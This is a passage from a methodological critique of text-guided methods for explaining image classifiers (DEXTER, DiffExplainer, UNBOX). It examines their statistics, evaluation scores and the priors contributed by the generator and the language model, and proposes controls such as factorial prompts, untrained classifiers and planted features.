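Comparing *DEXTER* with DiffExplainer gives some evidence of what real words change, because *DEXTER* has to use them in its search and DiffExplainer doesn't. In the study by Carnemolla and colleagues, 100 online workers each compared 15 generated images with highlighted regions and chose among eight answers: shape, color, texture, material, meaning, context, several elements, or none.

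Their answers leaned toward meaning and context for *DEXTER* and toward shape, texture and color for DiffExplainer, but the difference is small. The reported $\chi^2$ of 15.36 matches a comparison of the two methods across all eight answer options. With 1,500 answers, Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is $\sqrt{15.36/1500} \approx 0.10$. The test also assumes that the answers are independent, but each worker gave 15 of them and each image received about ten. Accounting for this dependence would weaken the result, and the $p$ of 0.032 is already close to the usual 0.05 threshold.

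A language prior would produce a difference in this direction. A prompt made of nouns yields pictures of recognizable things, while a free vector can produce a texture that has no name. But the study can't show which pictures are closer to what the unit prefers. Suppose a unit responds to gray fur, and the highlighted region of a photograph covers a husky. If *DEXTER* draws a husky, a worker will probably answer "meaning". If DiffExplainer draws a patch of gray fur, the worker will answer "texture". The patch is the better explanation of that unit, but the workers' answers don't measure how well a picture explains the unit.

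A failure in *UNBOX* suggests the same thing. Carnemolla and colleagues write that their search "inherently favors high-level, nameable concepts", and give the class "howler monkey" as an example. Many ImageNet photographs of howler monkeys show dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes. They argue that these cues are difficult to put into words, so rewriting the prompt barely changes the probability. The search then goes back and forth without settling.

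That account is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Foliage in general is easy to name, and the *DEXTER* report on this class produced the cues "lush, green environments" and "natural habitat", although for a different classifier, the robust ResNet-50. The problem may also be the generator, since the robust ResNet-50 recognized none of the howler monkeys that Stable Diffusion generated from the class name. *UNBOX* uses Flux, which may draw the animal better. And since *UNBOX* reports a change only when the probability moves by more than 0.0001, it could miss the right direction even if the language model suggested it. A gradient-guided picture of leaves that scores high without a monkey would be good evidence for the group's explanation.

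The vision transformer's "horizontal bar" class is a clearer case. It often responded to straight lines, and the heatmaps frequently highlighted the edge of some unrelated object. The team noticed this by looking at the generated pictures together with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses the classifier's gradients. Someone auditing a paid online service can't compute those heatmaps, and would have to guess from the words and pictures alone that the various objects had a straight edge in common.

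### Scores that reward a good photograph

CLIP-IQA scores an image by comparing it with "Good photo" and "Bad photo", which builds a preference for good photos into the evaluation. *DEXTER* beat DiffExplainer on this score by 0.94 to 0.89. But the right explanation for a unit that responds to blur is a blurred picture. The 2016 team had such units in the classifier they trained on blurred photographs, so their washed-out pictures were correct, though CLIP-IQA would presumably score them lower.

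Carnemolla and colleagues added a version of the score with the class name in both phrases, so that an image for "bee" is compared with "Good photo of a bee" and "Bad photo of a bee". They intend it to measure how well the image matches the target class. If it does, a method gets a lower score for exposing a bias. The flowers generated for CaffeNet's "bee" class are a poor photo of a bee, so a method that hid the bias by drawing a bee would score better.

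It is doubtful that the class name has this effect, though. The score is

$$\frac{e^{s_{\text{good}}}}{e^{s_{\text{good}}} + e^{s_{\text{bad}}}},$$

where $s_{\text{good}}$ and $s_{\text{bad}}$ are the image's scaled similarities to the two phrases. If a bee in the picture raises both similarities by the same amount, the increase cancels. The reported numbers also look odd for a measure of whether the object is there. The 2016 method drew whole bees and whole ostriches, yet its score fell from 0.74 to 0.57 when the class name was added. DiffExplainer, which drew flowers and legs for those classes, stayed about the same (0.89 and 0.90). The scored images may have covered other classes, so this is only a hint. CLIP also supplies the generator's text encoder, which may favor pictures made from plain words.

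### Starting from the wrong word

The *DEXTER* paper reports two experiments meant to show that its explanations come from the classifier and not from BERT, Stable Diffusion or the report writer. In one, Carnemolla and colleagues started the search from a misleading pseudo-label, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average activation score over the 30 classes was 76.8%, compared with 75.4% when the search started from a random word. They conclude that optimizing against the classifier corrects biases from the other networks.

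The experiment varies only the starting word. According to the description of the method, every blank begins with an infinite reference loss. If that also held for the planted word, the first word drawn would have replaced it. BERT's biases, however, affect every draw throughout the search, and Stable Diffusion's biases affect every picture. Both networks were the same in the two conditions, so equal scores can't show how much either one contributes.

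The comparison also uses activation scores, not words. For the class "patio", the random start led through "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio". With the planted start, the recorded words were "restaurant", "school", "house", "pool" and "residence". Carnemolla and colleagues describe both paths as converging toward the most meaningful word, but a reader learns something different from "residence" than from "patio". Two searches can reach similar scores with different explanations, and an explanation that changes with the starting word partly reflects the search rather than the classifier.

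### Adding the report's cues

The other experiment tests the written reports. GPT-4o mini extracted up to five visual cues from the report on each class and added them to the class name, as in "a picture of a snorkel mask with young individuals and sharks". For each class, Stable Diffusion drew 100 pictures from this longer prompt and 100 from the class name alone, and the robust ResNet-50 classified them. The average activation score was 64.73% with the class name alone and 81.06% with the cues added. The score rose for twenty classes, fell for three and stayed the same for seven.

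The average gain of 16.33 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 7.4 to 25.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Nine classes already scored 100% from the name alone, so they couldn't improve. Of the other 21, all but "rifle" improved. The results for individual classes show how hard it is to explain the gain.

| Class | Cues added | Name alone | With cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniskirt | Women wearing miniskirts | 19 | 100 |
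| Puck | Ice hockey gameplay, player confrontations | 0 | 79 |
| Snorkel | Young individuals, sharks | 41 | 94 |
| Space bar | Grid layouts, framed artworks, black-and-white imagery | 6 | 57 |
| Cowboy boot | Various types of boots | 83 | 96 |
| Dog sled | Snowy landscapes, human-animal interaction, dog breeds | 98 | 100 |
| Rifle | People in dark clothing, jackets, sunglasses, aiming | 85 | 68 |

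For "puck", the classifier may rely on the hockey game, or mentioning the game may only have helped the generator draw the right object. Either would explain the rise in score from 0 to 79. The largest gain in the test, from "women wearing miniskirts", is ambiguous in the same way. The phrase repeats the class name and puts the garment on a person, which probably helps the generator at least as much as it informs us about the classifier.

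The result for "space bar" is more convincing, because mentioning framed artworks doesn't help the generator draw a key on a keyboard. The 51-point rise suggests that the classifier accepts grid-like pictures as keyboards, although "grid layouts" may also have led the generator to draw real keyboards more often and outer space less often. The two-point gain for "dog sled" is small enough to be chance in a sample of 100 pictures.

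ChatGPT's descriptions scored lower than the bare class name on the same classes. This is some evidence for the value of the reports, since it shows that extra text from a language model doesn't raise the score on its own. A closer control would ask a model to name typical cues for each class without showing it a report, and attach them in the same sentence form. If this also produced "a puck with ice hockey gameplay", the gain would not come from the search.

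Leaving the class name out of the prompt would be just as useful. If the classifier labels pictures of hockey players "puck" when no puck is in view, the cue is enough to produce the label without the object. The prompts also contain several cues, so a rise doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Snow, sleds and a hundred pictures

A wrong word can score almost as well as the right one if the generator often adds the thing the unit detects. Suppose a unit responds only to snow, and the generator puts snow in 95% of its pictures of dog sleds. The prompt "snow" might produce visible snow 97% of the time, since an occasional picture will show something like a snow leopard on bare rock. The prompt "dog sled" would then activate the unit almost as often as "snow" does.

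The unit then activates on 95% of the "dog sled" pictures and 97% of the "snow" pictures. With 100 pictures per prompt, the standard error of the first figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points, and that of the second is 1.7. The standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, which is more than the difference itself. "Dog sled" will score at least as high as "snow" nearly three times in ten. It would take about 1,500 pictures per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level.

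The search itself has far less evidence. With one picture per prompt, both prompts activate the unit 92% of the time. The template may then determine which prompt the search chooses, because "a picture of a sled" is ordinary English and "a picture of a snow" is not. A reader who gets "sled" as the explanation will believe the unit detects sleds.

More pictures of the same two kinds would give a more precise comparison without answering the underlying question. The score $S$ of a prompt $t$ mixes two things:

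$$S(t) = \sum_c P(c \mid t)\, r(c).$$

Here $c$ is the content of the scene, $P(c \mid t)$ is how often the generator draws that content for the prompt, and $r(c)$ is how often such scenes activate the unit. Only $r$ describes the unit. With sled and snow each present or absent, there are four kinds of scene, each with an unknown value of $r$, but two prompts give only two equations.

A two-by-two design supplies all four, with prompts for a sled in snow, a sled on sand, a snowy field and a sandy field. If the generator drew exactly what each prompt describes, four different units would activate at these rates, in percent.

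| What the unit needs | Sled, snow | Sled, sand | Snow only | Sand only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A sled | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Both together | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sled in snow fully activates all four units, so a search for the highest score can end at that prompt for any of them. The units differ only in the other columns. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the rates from left to right, the average effect of adding snow is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(a-b)+(c-d)]$, and that of adding a sled is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(a-c)+(b-d)]$.

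Real generators don't follow instructions this well. A model trained on thousands of photographs of sleds in snow may add snow to the beach. If it does so in 10% of the sled-on-sand pictures, the four rates for the snow unit become 99, 10, 98 and 0. The estimated effect of snow is then 93.5 points. The estimated effect of the sled is 5.5 points with a standard error of 1.7, which comes from the unwanted snow but could be mistaken for a small, real response to sleds.

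To fix this, a person or a separate detector has to sort the pictures by what they show, not by what the prompt requested. The ten snowy beaches then leave the sand group, and the sled's effect drops to half a point. Li and colleagues' agent makes part of this comparison when it draws the object with and without a suspected attribute. The full comparison also needs scenes without the object.

### Controls that would measure the priors

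Swapping the generator while keeping the classifier fixed is the most direct way to check how the generator affects the words a search finds. If the words change, some of them depended on the generator. The choice of generator can make a large difference. Metzen and colleagues' search was far worse at ranking planted errors with two later versions of Stable Diffusion, and *LINE*'s automatic scores dropped with a Flux model.

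*DEXTER* and *UNBOX* differ in much besides their generators, so comparing the words they find doesn't isolate the generator's effect. Disagreement between two generators would be more informative than agreement, since both may have learned from similar photographs of sleds.

An untrained classifier, with random weights, can be used to test the rest of the chain. It has learned nothing, so any explanation must come from the priors. *UNBOX* might pass easily, because such a network typically gives each of 1,000 classes a probability near 0.001 and the search records a prompt only at 0.01 or above, so it would probably return an empty list. *DEXTER* has to put a word in every blank, so it always returns something. Its report stage could also run, because an untrained network often assigns nearly every picture to the same class, which would soon supply the 50 pictures that the captioner needs.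 The test would then be whether the report writer, given the name of that class, reports that the pictures show no pattern. Chiaburu and colleagues used shuffled captions as a similar control, and the score dropped to zero, as it should.

The three classifiers that the 2016 team trained on altered photographs would also be a good test for prompt search, because the right answers are known and at least one is hard to put into words. There is no common word for a photograph cut into quarters and shuffled, as there is for a blurred one.

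A planted feature of this sort can separate the effects of the two priors. Suppose a researcher adds a faint diagonal pattern to every training photograph of one class, and the classifier learns to use it. The researcher can then run DiffExplainer and DEXTER on that classifier with the same generator. If DiffExplainer's soft prompt produces the pattern and DEXTER's words don't, language is the obstacle. If neither does, the generator probably can't draw the pattern, or both searches got stuck, and a method that steers the image directly, such as DiG-IN, could help to decide which. Li and colleagues' 130 models can't be used to test this, because their planted dependencies are on attributes with ordinary names.

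In such a case, the word search will still return some word, perhaps "fabric". The warning sign would be a low activation compared with real photographs that carry the pattern. The same comparison works for any unit, planted or not, if a few photographs are available. If the best prompt activates the unit far less than the strongest photographs do, the words are missing something. The prompt "water" fell short in this way for DiG-IN's water units.

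Real photographs also provide the only check that doesn't involve the generator. Anyone can collect photographs that match the words the search returned and others that don't, then compare the classifier's responses. Photographs of sleds without snow are rare, but some exist, such as those of wheeled sleds in summer training. A few dozen could show whether the pairing of sled and snow misled the search. Kopf and colleagues' results are encouraging for class names, since class units responded about as strongly to generated pictures as to real ones. The results for hidden units are less encouraging, since Zaigrajew and colleagues found weak correlations in their test on real photographs.
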